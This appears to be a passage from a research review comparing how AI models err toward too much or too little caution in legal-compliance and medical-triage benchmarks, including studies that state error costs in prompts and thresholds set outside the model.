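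A question helps only if it brings out the missing fact. Zhang and colleagues scored agreement with the court on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. On the incomplete consultations, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.431 without asking anything. It scored 0.557 after a conversation that supplied the missing fact and 0.386 after one that did not, so an off-target question takes up the person's time and makes the answer worse.

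People without legal training are the most likely to need such questions. When students wrote up cases from memory, law students included 86.6% of the decisive facts and other students included 68.1%. A language model simulated LexPilot's users and answered cooperatively, whereas a real person might misunderstand a question or give up.

LexPilot's agreement scores don't show whether wrong predictions encouraged hopeless claims or discouraged good ones. That difference matters because someone wrongly told they will lose may never sue, just as Hansen did not apply for her benefits.

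### Separate scores can mislead too

*OmniCompliance-100K* reports separate F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for permitted and prohibited cases. It covers 74 laws and policies with 106,009 cases gathered from the web, 62% of them prohibited. Llama 3.2 3B scored about 23 points lower on permitted cases than on prohibited ones under California's privacy law, and about 29 points lower under HIPAA.

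This looks like a strong tendency to prohibit too much, but F1 scores also depend on the mix of permitted and prohibited cases. Suppose a model gets 10% of each group wrong. If the groups are the same size, both F1 scores are 90%. If nine in ten cases are prohibited, the permitted score drops to 64% and the prohibited score rises to 94%, a gap of 30 points even though the model makes both errors at the same rate. With the collection's overall mix, the gap would be under five points, but the mix for a single law may be more lopsided. Reporting the false-permission and false-prohibition rates would avoid this problem.

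*Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (Alashwali and Alhuzali, 2026) counted disagreements between GPT-5 and the two researchers by direction. The researchers and GPT-5 checked 91 privacy policies from shopping websites against Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL), answering four questions about each, such as whether it explained how to file a complaint. GPT-5 agreed with the researchers on 298 of 364 answers. It was stricter in 40 cases, meaning less willing to accept that a policy covered the point, and more permissive in 20. The researchers attributed the other six disagreements to simple mistakes, four of them their own.

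| What the policy should tell customers | GPT-5 stricter | GPT-5 more permissive |
|---|---|---|
| How long the site keeps their data | 0 | 2 |
| That they can have their data destroyed | 2 | 3 |
| That they can get a copy of their data | 31 | 7 |
| How to complain | 7 | 8 |
| **Total** | **40** | **20** |

The two-to-one ratio comes from a single question, about copies, which included the Saudi requirement that the copy be "in a readable and clear format". Alashwali and Alhuzali accepted policies that promised a copy without mentioning the format, while GPT-5 usually did not. On the other three questions combined, GPT-5 was stricter in 9 cases and more permissive in 13. A small change in the wording of one question could therefore have reversed the study's apparent finding about the direction of errors.

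Ten of the 20 permissive answers seem to have a more worrying cause, which is that the policy used terms from other laws and GPT-5 gave them the meanings they have in those laws. Under the GDPR, for example, a right of access includes a right to a copy, but the Saudi rules treat these as separate rights. GPT-5 accepted policies that mentioned only access or the right to transfer data. An assistant that applies a better-known law instead of the local one will give false permissions where the local law is stricter and false prohibitions where it is more lenient.

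### Who decides what counts as an error

A benchmark can reliably show the direction of an error only if its answer key is correct. In the Saudi study, the key was the researchers' reading of the policies. They chose to overlook that the policies lacked the words about format, but the rules include those words, so GPT-5's stricter answers may be legally correct.

The labels in *OmniCompliance-100K* are weaker. An AI agent built on xAI's Grok-4.1 searched for the cases and also decided whether each one broke the rule. Human reviewers checked 2,220 cases, but only for relevance to the rule. In one published example, the French company Mistral gave few safety details when it released an AI model in 2023. The agent labeled this a violation of a California law that took effect in 2026. Also, the passage cited as the rule only explains why the legislature wanted the law. A model that answered "permitted"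 would be right, but the benchmark would count its answer as a false permission.

LexPilot has a more reliable answer key because its verdicts come from real courts, but its consultations are invented, as are the AI Act cases that Li and colleagues used. The writer of an invented case chooses which facts to include, and real users may leave out different ones. Models could therefore make different errors in practice than they do on these benchmarks, even if every label were correct.

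None of these studies measured harm. Each counts a wrong "permitted" as one error, whether it concerns a shop's complaints procedure or a child's medical data. To estimate from evidence how harmful one kind of error is relative to the other, researchers would need to follow people who receive wrong answers of each kind and record what they do next.

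## Medical benchmarks on advising too little care and too much

Medicine has long counted errors toward too little care separately from errors toward too much, so its AI benchmarks show more about the direction of errors than most legal ones do. Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. **Under-triage** is advice to seek less urgent care than the patient needs, and **over-triage** is advice to seek more. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency department visits, in which staff misjudged the urgency of 32.2% of visits but under-triaged only 3.3%. About nine in ten of their errors were therefore over-triage.

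### How far the likeness to rules goes

Telling a patient who needs urgent care that they can wait resembles a false permission. Sending someone with a cold to the emergency department resembles the kind of false prohibition that invents a duty.

Medical and regulatory advice differ first in who is harmed by too little caution. A patient who wrongly stays at home usually suffers the harm themselves, while a hospital that wrongly publishes a dataset harms other people. In medicine, the error that burdens other people is over-triage, which adds to crowding in emergency departments. Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) note in *CARE-Bench* that crowded departments tend to have longer delays and worse outcomes.

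A patient told to wait may also feel worse and go to hospital after all, though a stroke leaves little time for that. A research group that has released identifiable data gets no similar warning that something is wrong.

Urgency is also a matter of degree, and often no text settles it. In *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), emergency physicians rated 667 cases and disagreed too much on 217 of them for any single answer to count as correct.

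Finally, the cautious advice is to act when the question is about chest pain and to do nothing when it is about a dataset. An assistant that declines to answer may therefore leave the research group safer but the patient in more danger.

### ChatGPT Health

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on short case descriptions written by clinicians. The test used a four-level scale: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. According to Hua and colleagues, the tool's advice was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of the cases that people could have managed at home.

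These figures suggest trouble telling emergencies from home-care cases more than a lean in one direction. A tool that simply advised too little care would miss emergencies but get the home-care cases right. Making this one more cautious would catch more emergencies but send even more people to a doctor unnecessarily. In a later re-analysis, researchers stated the consequences of both errors in the prompt.

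Linzmayer and colleagues reused 78 of the vignettes, and in 34 of them either of two neighbouring levels is acceptable. The 51.6% figure excludes these edge cases, so reasonable disagreement among doctors is unlikely to explain the failures. But only 12 of the 78 are clear emergencies and only 8 are clear home-care cases, so the percentages describe how one product handled a small number of situations.

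Leaving out edge cases, where either of two urgency levels is acceptable, also removes the best evidence of how a system leans when the right level is unclear. Linzmayer and colleagues had 170 such cases across all their sources. Among acceptable answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the more urgent level 74.5% of the time and GPT-5-mini chose it 37.2% of the time, so the two models lean in opposite directions even when neither is wrong.

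### The same cases as a set question and as a conversation

Linzmayer and colleagues drew their 914 cases from five public collections, including chatbot conversations and posts on a Reddit medical forum. Their main results use 527 cases with one clearly correct level. Twelve models answered each case both as a set question, where they picked one of the four levels, and in a conversation, where they replied freely and GPT-4.1 judged which level the reply recommended.

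| Model | Over-triage, set question | Over-triage, conversation | Under-triage, set question | Under-triage, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.7% | 2.4% | 7.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.2% | 4.9% | 8.5% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% | 6.8% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.1% | 8.0% | 4.2% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3% | 2.5% | 15.4% | 35.7% |

All twelve models over-triaged less and under-triaged more in conversation than on the set question. Nine of them erred more often towards too much care on the set question, but in conversation all twelve erred more often towards too little.

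Accuracy would not have revealed the change. GPT-5.4 was 77.2% accurate in both formats, although its under-triage doubled. Gemini 2.5 Flash became more accurate in conversation, rising from 70.8% to 78.0%, while its under-triage more than tripled. For eleven of the twelve models, the conversational errors are the more costly set if one under-triage is at least twice as bad as one over-triage. (This counts a miss by one level the same as a miss by three.)

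The percentages are shares of all 527 cases, half of which were emergencies. When each error is instead counted as a share of the cases in which it could occur, Claude Opus 4.7's under-triage rose from about 8% to 29%, and its over-triage fell from about 15% to 5%.

The shift comes from how the models phrase their replies. When the two formats produced different levels, the conversational reply was the less urgent one 91% of the time. Replies to emergencies often began with softer advice, such as calling a doctor, and only later listed the signs that require emergency care. The IRS assistant's answer about the MBA had the same flaw.

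A legal benchmark that accepts only "permitted" or "prohibited" as answers would miss this kind of error. A model might choose "prohibited" from a list but tell a user, "You can usually share this kind of data, provided that...", and a hurried reader may stop before the condition.

The harm the softer replies would do depends on whether patients read to the end. GPT-4.1 agreed with one human rater on 75% of a sample of replies and with the other on 84%, while the two raters agreed with each other on 73%. But both raters were on the research team, and nobody tested what a frightened patient would do after reading the same replies.

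### What a short instruction changes

Hua and colleagues tested whether models give the right advice at each stage as a patient reveals more. They rebuilt 500 cases from medical dialogues and similar sources. At each stage, the right response was to ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend an ordinary appointment or recommend urgent care. Eleven models responded to 269 held-out stages twice, once with only the patient's words and once with an added instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented.

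"Missed care" below is how often the model did not recommend a professional to patients who needed one. "Unnecessary care" is how often it recommended one to patients who didn't.

| Model | Missed care, no instruction | Missed care, with instruction | Unnecessary care, no instruction | Unnecessary care, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 5.5% | 43.1% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.8% | 4.8% | 34.1% | 48.0% |
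| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.2% | 17.8% | 61.8% | 35.0% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 6.8% | 4.1% | 64.2% | 59.3% |
| Gemini Pro | 78.8% | 63.7% | 6.5% | 14.6% |

The instruction reduced missed care in ten of the eleven models and increased unnecessary care in nine. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the opposite, making about 33 fewer unnecessary recommendations and missing about 17 more patients who needed care. That exchange is worthwhile only if a missed patient is less than about twice as bad as an unnecessary referral, and many doctors would reject it. Haiku still had the best overall score with the instruction, a macro-F1 (the equally weighted average of the F1 scores for the four responses) of 63.4, up from 44.5.

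After the instruction to be safe, Gemini Flash Lite seems to have improved in both directions, but it failed to recommend urgent care in 10 of the 51 urgent cases, up from 3. It was one of five models, out of eleven, that missed more urgent cases. A scale with several levels has several thresholds, and an instruction can improve a model's judgment at one threshold while making it worse at another. The same could happen to a compliance assistant that distinguishes "allowed", "allowed with approval" and "forbidden".

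Models did worst when the right response was to ask for more information. They did so in 19.0% of these cases without the instruction and 33.5% with it. More often they recommended a non-urgent appointment. One user wrote only that they felt dizzy and wanted to know what to do. ChatGPT told the user to sit or lie down, listed more than a dozen warning signs that call for an ambulance, and put its questions at the end. Hua and colleagues think the questions should have been the main response, with brief safety advice.

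In 74 of the 123 cases where a recommendation counted as unnecessary in the table, the right response was to ask for more information. Some of the "unnecessary care" was therefore advice given too early, and the patient may have needed a doctor.

The length limit may have cut off 14.3% of replies without the instruction and 4.0% with it, so some of the apparent reduction in missed care may come from shorter replies that reached their recommendation before the cutoff.

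### How the patient words the question

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five older models with ten physicians on three yes/no questions: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they need a test, referral or other resource. "Harm" here mainly means failing to provide needed care, and "overburden" means escalating unnecessarily. Most of the models overburdened more than the physicians did.

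High accuracy again hid a lean towards too much care. Llama 3.3 70B was 89.5% accurate on whether the patient needed a visit, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on "yes" cases and on "no" cases, was only 68.6%. If most patients needed a visit, as seems likely, these figures imply that Llama sent about 60% of those who didn't need one to a clinician anyway and missed only 1% or 2% of those who did. By the same calculation, GPT-4o sent about 6% unnecessarily and missed about 3%, so it was possible to catch nearly all the patients who needed a visit without sending most of the others.

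Gourabathina and colleagues then changed the patient's gender or tone while trying not to alter the medical facts. They measured the effect on accuracy in cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0, while the physicians' accuracy barely changed.

Hedged wording in a patient's message could lead the models to recommend more care or less. In one case, a patient had stomach pain after a spicy lunch. When the message was reworded with "might" and "possibly", all five models switched to recommending a test or other resource, which the physicians thought unnecessary for both versions. In another, a cancer patient had found swallowing painful for a week and asked whether treatment was the cause. The reworded message said "some difficulty" and asked whether this was "likely" a side effect. Four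 of the five models stopped recommending a visit or any tests, although the physicians still recommended both.

The second case is more worrying for regulatory advice. People who hope to hear "yes" may present their facts in a reassuring way, and a model that responds to the tone will give them more false permissions.

### The best overall score and the fewest dangerous errors

In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) had six language models sort 300 messages from a medical website into four levels of urgency. "Few-shot" means the prompt included a few worked examples. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best macro-F1, 0.475, compared with 0.404 for GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-4o-mini had the lowest under-triage rate, 5.3%. It placed 62 of the 63 urgent or emergency messages in one of the top two levels, while Haiku placed 55 there.

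Haiku was slightly better at the top of the scale, where it classified 17 of the 26 emergencies correctly, compared with 16 for GPT-4o-mini. The choice between them therefore depends on which boundary matters more to the clinic, and the comparison is based on few urgent messages. The answer key is also uncertain, because two researchers produced it by revising labels from another Claude model, and no clinician settled the disagreements.

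Zhu and colleagues found a similar split with newer models. They turned 4,041 real emergency department records into simulated conversations between a triage clinician and a patient. Models read finished conversations and predicted the urgency level staff had recorded, on a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Of the eleven models, Claude Fable 5 scored best on all three overall measures but under-triaged 41.3% of cases. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, had the lowest under-triage rate, at 33.7%, but much weaker overall scores.

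Comparing these rates with the 3.3% for hospital staff is unfair to the models, because Zhu and colleagues treat the level that staff recorded as the right answer. If those staff over-triaged as often as the staff in the study of five million visits, a model that judged a patient correctly would often count as having under-triaged them. A compliance benchmark that took its labels from a cautious legal department would likewise make accurate models look reckless.

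Zhu and colleagues also examined whether models are less confident when they make a severe error, defined as assigning level 4 or 5 to a patient whom staff had placed at level 1 or 2. Most models with enough severe errors to compare were about as confident as when they were right, or more confident, but GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident.

Passing low-confidence cases to a human should catch some of those two models' severe errors, but it would do little for most of the other models. A high permission threshold has the same weakness.

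MedGemma-1.5-4B, a small medical model, made no severe errors because it never used levels 4 and 5. It had the lowest macro-F1 of the eleven models.

### Doing nothing can be the dangerous choice

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) provide strong evidence that an assistant that says less to avoid giving harmful advice isn't automatically safe. They took 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and added 1,000 variants. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how far the benefit of each outweighed its harm. An AI system could err by recommending a harmful action or by leaving out a needed one.

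Following a system's advice risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser that recommended nothing, and it risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than the worst system they report on.

The 37% comes from cases in which a doctor already thought specialist advice was necessary. Inaction was unusually risky in those cases, so the figure is not an estimate for health questions in general. A real doctor who received no advice would still do something. The figure applies best to people with no one else to ask, for whom a refusal may well mean that nothing happens.

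Omissions also depend partly on how much a system writes. Prompts that encouraged complete recommendations improved the performance of general language models but worsened that of specialised clinical tools. Human review won't necessarily correct omissions. In a randomised study with 101 doctors, Wu and colleagues found that AI assistance improved the doctors' plans, but the doctors often left out valuable actions the AI had suggested.

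In regulatory advice, the effect of not answering depends on what the person would do without an answer. A nurse who asks whether she must report a medication error and gets no answer may not report it, which has the same effect as a false permission. If a family gets no answer about a benefit and gives up on claiming it, the effect is that of a false prohibition. A developer has to know which of these is likely before treating a refusal as the cautious option.

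### Why the tests disagree about direction

| Test | Form of answer | More common error |
|---|---|---|
| Linzmayer and colleagues, set question | One of four levels | Too much care in 9 of 12 models |
| Linzmayer and colleagues, conversation | Free text | Too little care in 12 of 12 models |
| Hua and colleagues, no instruction | Free text | Too much care in 8 of 11 models |
| Gourabathina and colleagues | Yes or no | More unnecessary care than physicians in most of 5 models |
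| Wu and colleagues | Free text for doctors | Omissions made up over 80% of severe errors |

The answer format explains part of the pattern. In both tests with fixed answers, models usually erred towards too much care. But the free-text tests gave conflicting results, even for the same model. In the conversational test by Linzmayer and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 under-triaged about ten times as often as it over-triaged. In the test by Hua and colleagues, without the added instruction, it over-triaged 32.7% of cases and under-triaged 17.5%.

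The mix of cases is probably the main reason. Half of Linzmayer and colleagues' clear cases were emergencies, which a model can under-triage but not over-triage. Only 19% of Hua and colleagues' cases were urgent, and in more than a quarter the patient had not yet said enough for the model to recommend any care. Differences between the two scales and in how the judging models read mixed advice may also have contributed.

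The studies of omissions and the studies of unnecessary care are easier to reconcile, because they measured different things. A model can send too many people to a doctor and still leave an essential test out of a treatment plan. Wu and colleagues also weighted errors by severity, while the triage studies mostly counted them, so both sets of results could be right if a model often makes small errors towards too much care and rarely makes serious ones towards too little.

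A hospital therefore can't assume that a model that is cautious on one of these tests will be cautious elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.7 seems to advise too little care on one test and too much on another, and neither result predicts which way it would err on the hospital's own patients.

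## Experiments that state the costs in the prompt

A hospital that cannot predict which way a model will err could tell the model which error is worse, and by how much. This helps only if the model's answers change by the right amount. For example, a model told that a missed emergency and an unnecessary hospital visit are equally bad should send someone in when the chance of an emergency is above 50%. If it is told that a missed emergency is ten times as bad, it should lower that threshold to about 9%.

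Two studies from 2026 stated the costs in the prompt, and their results seem to disagree. In Yamin and colleagues' study of emergency triage, capable models mostly followed the stated costs. In Liu and colleagues' study of diabetes risk, most combinations of model and wording failed basic tests.

### Recovering the ratio behind a model's decisions

Yamin and colleagues reused the written cases from the ChatGPT Health test, in which the tool had sent too few emergencies to hospital. They reduced the four levels of urgency to a single question, whether the patient needs emergency care now. They then put it to six GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models, each at three levels of reasoning. Their method recovers the cost ratio that a model's decisions imply:

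1. Ask for the probability that the patient needs emergency care, without mentioning costs or decisions.
2. In a separate conversation, ask whether the patient should go to the emergency department now, yes or no.
3. Across all the cases, find the probability threshold that best explains the decisions, and convert it into a cost ratio.

Models do not switch from "no" to "yes" at one exact probability, so the third step fits a curve. The approach comes from Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, and assumes that a model is more likely to choose an action the lower its expected cost. Let p be the stated probability of an emergency, M the cost of missing one and U the cost of an unnecessary visit. For a yes-or-no choice, the assumption gives

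log-odds of "yes" = p × M − (1 − p) × U.

The right-hand side is zero when p = U / (M + U), where the model is equally likely to answer yes or no. If this point is at p = 0.25 on the fitted curve, the implied ratio of M to U is 0.75 to 0.25, or 3 to 1. We can recover only the ratio, because doubling both costs has the same effect on the curve as making the decisions less random.

Asking a model for its ratio is no substitute for recovering it. In the diagnosis tasks that Yamin and colleagues used to develop the method, the ratios that four models reported predicted only 24% to 58% of their decisions, while the recovered ratios predicted 61% to 82%.

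The method compares a model's decisions with the model's own stated probabilities, so it needs no answer key. But if those probabilities are wrong, the implied ratio can look safer than it is. Suppose a model always states half the true probability and refers patients when the stated figure exceeds 10%. Its implied ratio is 9 to 1, but it refers patients only when the true probability exceeds 20%, which corresponds to a ratio of 4 to 1. Most of the models in the triage study stated poorly calibrated probabilities.

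The method also assumes that the stated probability reflects everything the model knows about the patient. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested this by predicting which patients were ill, first from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the model's diagnosis. If the probability held all the model's information, adding the diagnosis would not improve the prediction. Adding it reduced the squared prediction error by about 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for the weaker Llama 4 Scout. An implied ratio is therefore an approximation, and is more accurate for stronger models.

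### What stated costs changed in emergency triage

The main analysis covered 576 cases, of which 64 were emergencies. It left out 384 cases in which doctors were unsure whether the patient needed to go to an emergency department immediately. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5, all with high reasoning, ranked the 576 cases very well, with discrimination scores (AUROC) of 0.95 to 0.99. When Yamin and colleagues used all 1,248 available cases and counted the unclear ones as emergencies, the scores were 0.88 to 0.94.

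The 64 emergencies come from only four underlying cases, each of which appears in 16 versions that vary details such as the patient's race and sex. The larger set is a better guide to how well the models would rank new patients.

When the prompt didn't mention costs, the implied ratios ranged from moderately to strongly weighted against missing emergencies. They differed between models and between reasoning levels of the same model, so a hospital that raised the reasoning level to get better answers could change the balance of errors without meaning to. On the main cases, the other three models caught 94% to 100% of emergencies by default and unnecessarily referred 12% to 28% of non-emergency patients. ChatGPT Health had caught about 48% of emergencies and unnecessarily referred about 10% of non-emergency patients.

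Yamin and colleagues then stated the cost of each error in the prompt, using seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1, and told the model to minimise the expected cost. With ratios of 5 or 10, GPT-5-mini sent roughly 50% more of the emergencies to hospital without making more unnecessary referrals. On the larger set, the gain was roughly 30%, with slightly more unnecessary referrals.

Lowering a threshold normally increases both necessary and unnecessary referrals, so the first result suggests that something else changed too. ChatGPT Health had also caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same rate of unnecessary referrals. Stating the costs may have made the decisions more consistent with those probabilities, as well as more cautious. But there were only four underlying emergencies, so different answers on one or two could account for the whole gain.

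How closely a model followed the stated ratio depended on the model and on its reasoning:

- GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning switched on followed it closely over most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning.
- GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely moved when reasoning was off.
- Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction at every reasoning level but by less than the prompt asked, especially at extreme ratios.

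Results were similar when the prompt gave the threshold itself, such as 0.09, instead of the two costs. Converting costs into a threshold was therefore probably not the main obstacle for the models whose answers barely changed.

Yamin and colleagues could not run the experiment on ChatGPT Health because the version in the original test is no longer available, and its instructions and safeguards are not public. They used GPT-5-mini because reports named it as the underlying model, and its decisions matched the tool's published decisions more closely than the other models' decisions did. Stating the costs might have made ChatGPT Health safer, but its hidden instructions could also have interfered.

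### The mirror and coherence tests

Liu and colleagues used four older open models: Qwen 2.5 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion). The models read 768 records of women's glucose, blood pressure and similar measurements, and classified each woman's risk of developing diabetes as high or low in one word, with no reasoning. Liu and colleagues stated eleven cost ratios, from 1:20 to 20:1, and worded them in three ways. They recorded the probability of "high" relative to "low" as the next word, which can shift even when the answer stays the same.

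The **mirror test** checks whether a model takes account of which error costs more or reacts only to the number in the ratio. When the cost of missing a patient rises from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm, the model should move towards "high". When the cost of a false alarm rises from 2 to 20 times that of a missed patient, it should move towards "low". A model that reacts only to the number will move the same way both times. To pass, a model must move in the right direction for most patients in both comparisons.

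The **coherence test** covers the ratios in between. For each patient, it checks whether the model's leaning towards "high" rises with the ratio, separately for the five ratios that make missing a patient the worse error and the five that make a false alarm worse. Pooling all ten could hide a failure, because a model that responded only to which error was worse would still seem to put the ratios roughly in order.

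Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed both tests. The table shows the mirror test results for the original wording and for the two paraphrases given to the larger models. In paraphrase A, missing a patient was N times "as costly" as a false alarm, and in paraphrase B, a missed diagnosis was N times "more serious".

| Model | Wording | Patients moving correctly when misses cost more | Patients moving correctly when false alarms cost more | Result |
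|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Original | 99.9% | 78.6% | Pass |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Paraphrase A | 62.4% | 48.7% | Fail |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Paraphrase B | 19.8% | 97.0% | Fail |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Original | 94.4% | 85.8% | Pass |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Paraphrase A | 74.1% | 22.1% | Fail |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Paraphrase B | 0.3% | 37.4% | Fail |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 88.7% | 6.4% | Fail |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Original | 90.9% | 10.7% | Fail |

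With the original wording, the two small models moved towards "high" whenever the number grew, whichever error it described. More strangely, with paraphrase B, Qwen 32B moved towards "low" for nearly every patient as a missed diagnosis became more serious.

The count of two depends partly on which ratios Liu and colleagues compared. When they compared 10 with 2 instead of 20 with 2, the average shifts had the right directions in four combinations, including all three wordings for Llama 70B. When they compared 20 with 5, the shifts had the right directions in three combinations. The coherence test supports the count of two. In the two passing combinations, 78% and 85% of patients showed the right order on both sides, compared with at most 38% in the other ten.

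Passing both the mirror test and the coherence test is little evidence that a model adjusts to the stated costs by the right amount. The mirror test checks direction and the coherence test checks order, so a model that barely responded to a tenfold change in cost could pass both.

The failures do not seem to come from missing information. Liu and colleagues used linear probes, which look for a simple pattern in a model's internal activations that separates one group of cases from another. The probes recovered patients' risk about as well as conventional statistical models do, with an AUROC of about 0.83. They also identified which error the prompt had made more costly. In the early layers this may only reflect the different words in the prompts, but the probes could still identify the more costly error in the layers where the model formed its decision.

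However, 68% to 94% of Llama 70B's internal response to a larger stated cost was the same whichever error the cost applied to. This fits the mirror test, in which the models often reacted to the number alone. But Liu and colleagues did not test whether altering the activations would change the answers, so they cannot say whether this pattern caused the failures.

### Why the two studies disagree

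The studies differ in at least five ways, and only some of the differences have evidence behind them.

| Difference | Triage study | Diabetes study | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | Small to leading commercial models | 7 to 70 billion parameters | Larger models did better in both studies |
| Reasoning | Off, on or in between | Off | Turning it on helped some models in the triage study |
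| Wording of the costs | One wording, plus a version that gave the threshold | Three wordings | Large effect in the diabetes study, untested for triage |
| Question | Should the patient go to hospital? | Is the patient's risk high or low? | Untested |
| Readout | Threshold fitted to yes/no answers | Shift in the probability of the next word | Untested |

Reasoning has the best support, because the triage study compared the same models with and without it. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* also supports it. The paper gave six small models pairs of costs along with facts about a case. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated, and larger models did hardly better than smaller ones. When prompted to reason step by step, three of the models contradicted themselves in only 5% to 8%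 of decisions, but the other three still did so in at least 15%. Reasoning therefore seems to help only models that are already fairly capable.

Reasoning can't be the whole explanation. In the diagnosis tasks of Yamin and colleagues, stating the costs moved GPT-5's implied ratios in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons before answering, had more shifts in the wrong direction than GPT-5 at either reasoning level. Those tasks gave the models a third option, deferral, with its own cost, which may have made the instruction harder to follow.

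Wording may explain more of the disagreement than model size or reasoning. With the original wording, both of Liu and colleagues' larger models passed and both smaller ones failed, which is close to the triage result. The other failures came from paraphrased prompts. Yamin and colleagues did not paraphrase their list of costs, so nobody knows whether their models would have done better with paraphrases. Giving reasoning models several wordings of the same costs would be the most useful next experiment.

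The effect of the difference in the question should also be tested. Whether to send someone to hospital is a choice of action, and costs should affect it. Whether someone's risk is "high" sounds like a question of fact, and a model could reasonably treat the patient's risk as independent of what a mistake would cost. Unlike the triage prompt, Liu and colleagues' prompts did not tell the models to minimise expected cost. They list explicit decisions about actions as future work.

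The readout probably matters least for the strongest models. A model that closely follows seven ratios must respond to both the size and the direction of the cost, which is roughly what Liu and colleagues' tests look for. But nobody has run both procedures on the same models.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can instead keep the costs out of the prompt by having the model give only a probability, which ordinary software then compares with a threshold. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital could review a modest number of its own cases and pick the threshold that gives the lowest weighted total of errors at its chosen cost ratio.

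This prevents the stated costs from distorting the estimate. In *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, adding costs to the prompt shifted the directly stated probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond random variation, even though the facts had not changed. In regulatory advice, such a shift could misinform people about the law itself. A model told that false permissions are 20 times worse than false prohibitions might report that an act is probably unlawful, when it should say that the act is probably lawful but the remaining doubt is too large.

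The disadvantage is that the software receives only the probability. The test with added diagnoses showed that a model's decision can contain information missing from its stated probability, and applying a threshold outside the model loses that information.

How well calibrated a model must be depends on how the developer chooses the threshold. A threshold taken directly from the cost ratio, such as 0.952 for 20 to 1, requires accurate probabilities near that threshold. If only 85% of the cases that a model gives a 0.95 probability of being lawful are lawful, about 15% of the permissions near the threshold will be false instead of 5%. A good average calibration score can hide this error if few cases fall near the threshold. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, found that the usual correction, which adjusts all of a model's probabilities with a single number, can fail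 at the extreme values where a high cost ratio puts the threshold.

Too little confidence can do as much harm as too much. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) tested models that return probabilities on tasks such as applying a written policy to support tickets. Jev, the decision model from Demir's legal test, was systematically underconfident. When one error cost more than the other, choosing the action with the lowest expected cost under Jev's probabilities could do worse than taking its top answer. This is probably because an underconfident model assigns too much probability to unlikely options, so the costly ones have too much influence on the calculation.

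Choosing a threshold from labelled cases, as Elkan suggests, requires only that the model's scores rank cases well and have a stable relationship to the right answers. Yamin and colleagues chose their best thresholds using the same cases they used to test those thresholds, so those results are a best case.

Brom and Weigang tested thresholds meant to guarantee a target accuracy on the cases a model decides alone. Thresholds set only to meet the target on the sample missed it in 147 of 190 evaluations. A method with a statistical safety margin met it in all 190, but failed in some tests on new data. A threshold set for Jev in English to guarantee 95% accuracy achieved it in only 8 of 51 other language versions. A hospital would therefore need to check its threshold in each language its patients use.

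A change in wording or further training can also make a threshold obsolete. In Sharma and colleagues' test, rewording the same policy moved Jev's accuracy by as much as 24 percentage points, so the developer should fix the wording of the question before choosing the threshold. To account for further training, *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) measures the harm from keeping an old threshold separately from the harm that remains after choosing a new one.

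The outside threshold is better for a deployer with a few hundred reliable labels and a model that ranks cases well, because the deployer can inspect and change it without altering the prompt. Without labels, a deployer can reasonably state the costs to a capable reasoning model, provided they first recover the cost ratio implied by the model's decisions and check that it changes as intended under several wordings.

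### Legal questions

None of these experiments states a cost ratio and then measures how answers to legal questions change. Such a study may exist, but we have not found one.

The closest evidence concerns thresholds set outside the model. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) asked Jev to find eight kinds of unfair clause in online terms of service. Its F1 score was 0.50 with a cutoff of 0.5, and rose to 0.75 with cutoffs chosen on 1,000 labelled examples. Much of the weakness therefore came from the cutoff, and Jev could already rank the clauses fairly well. Jev had more trouble judging which clauses in German consumer contracts were void. Its AUROC on that task was 0.784, which reflects a weakness in ranking that no cutoff can fix.

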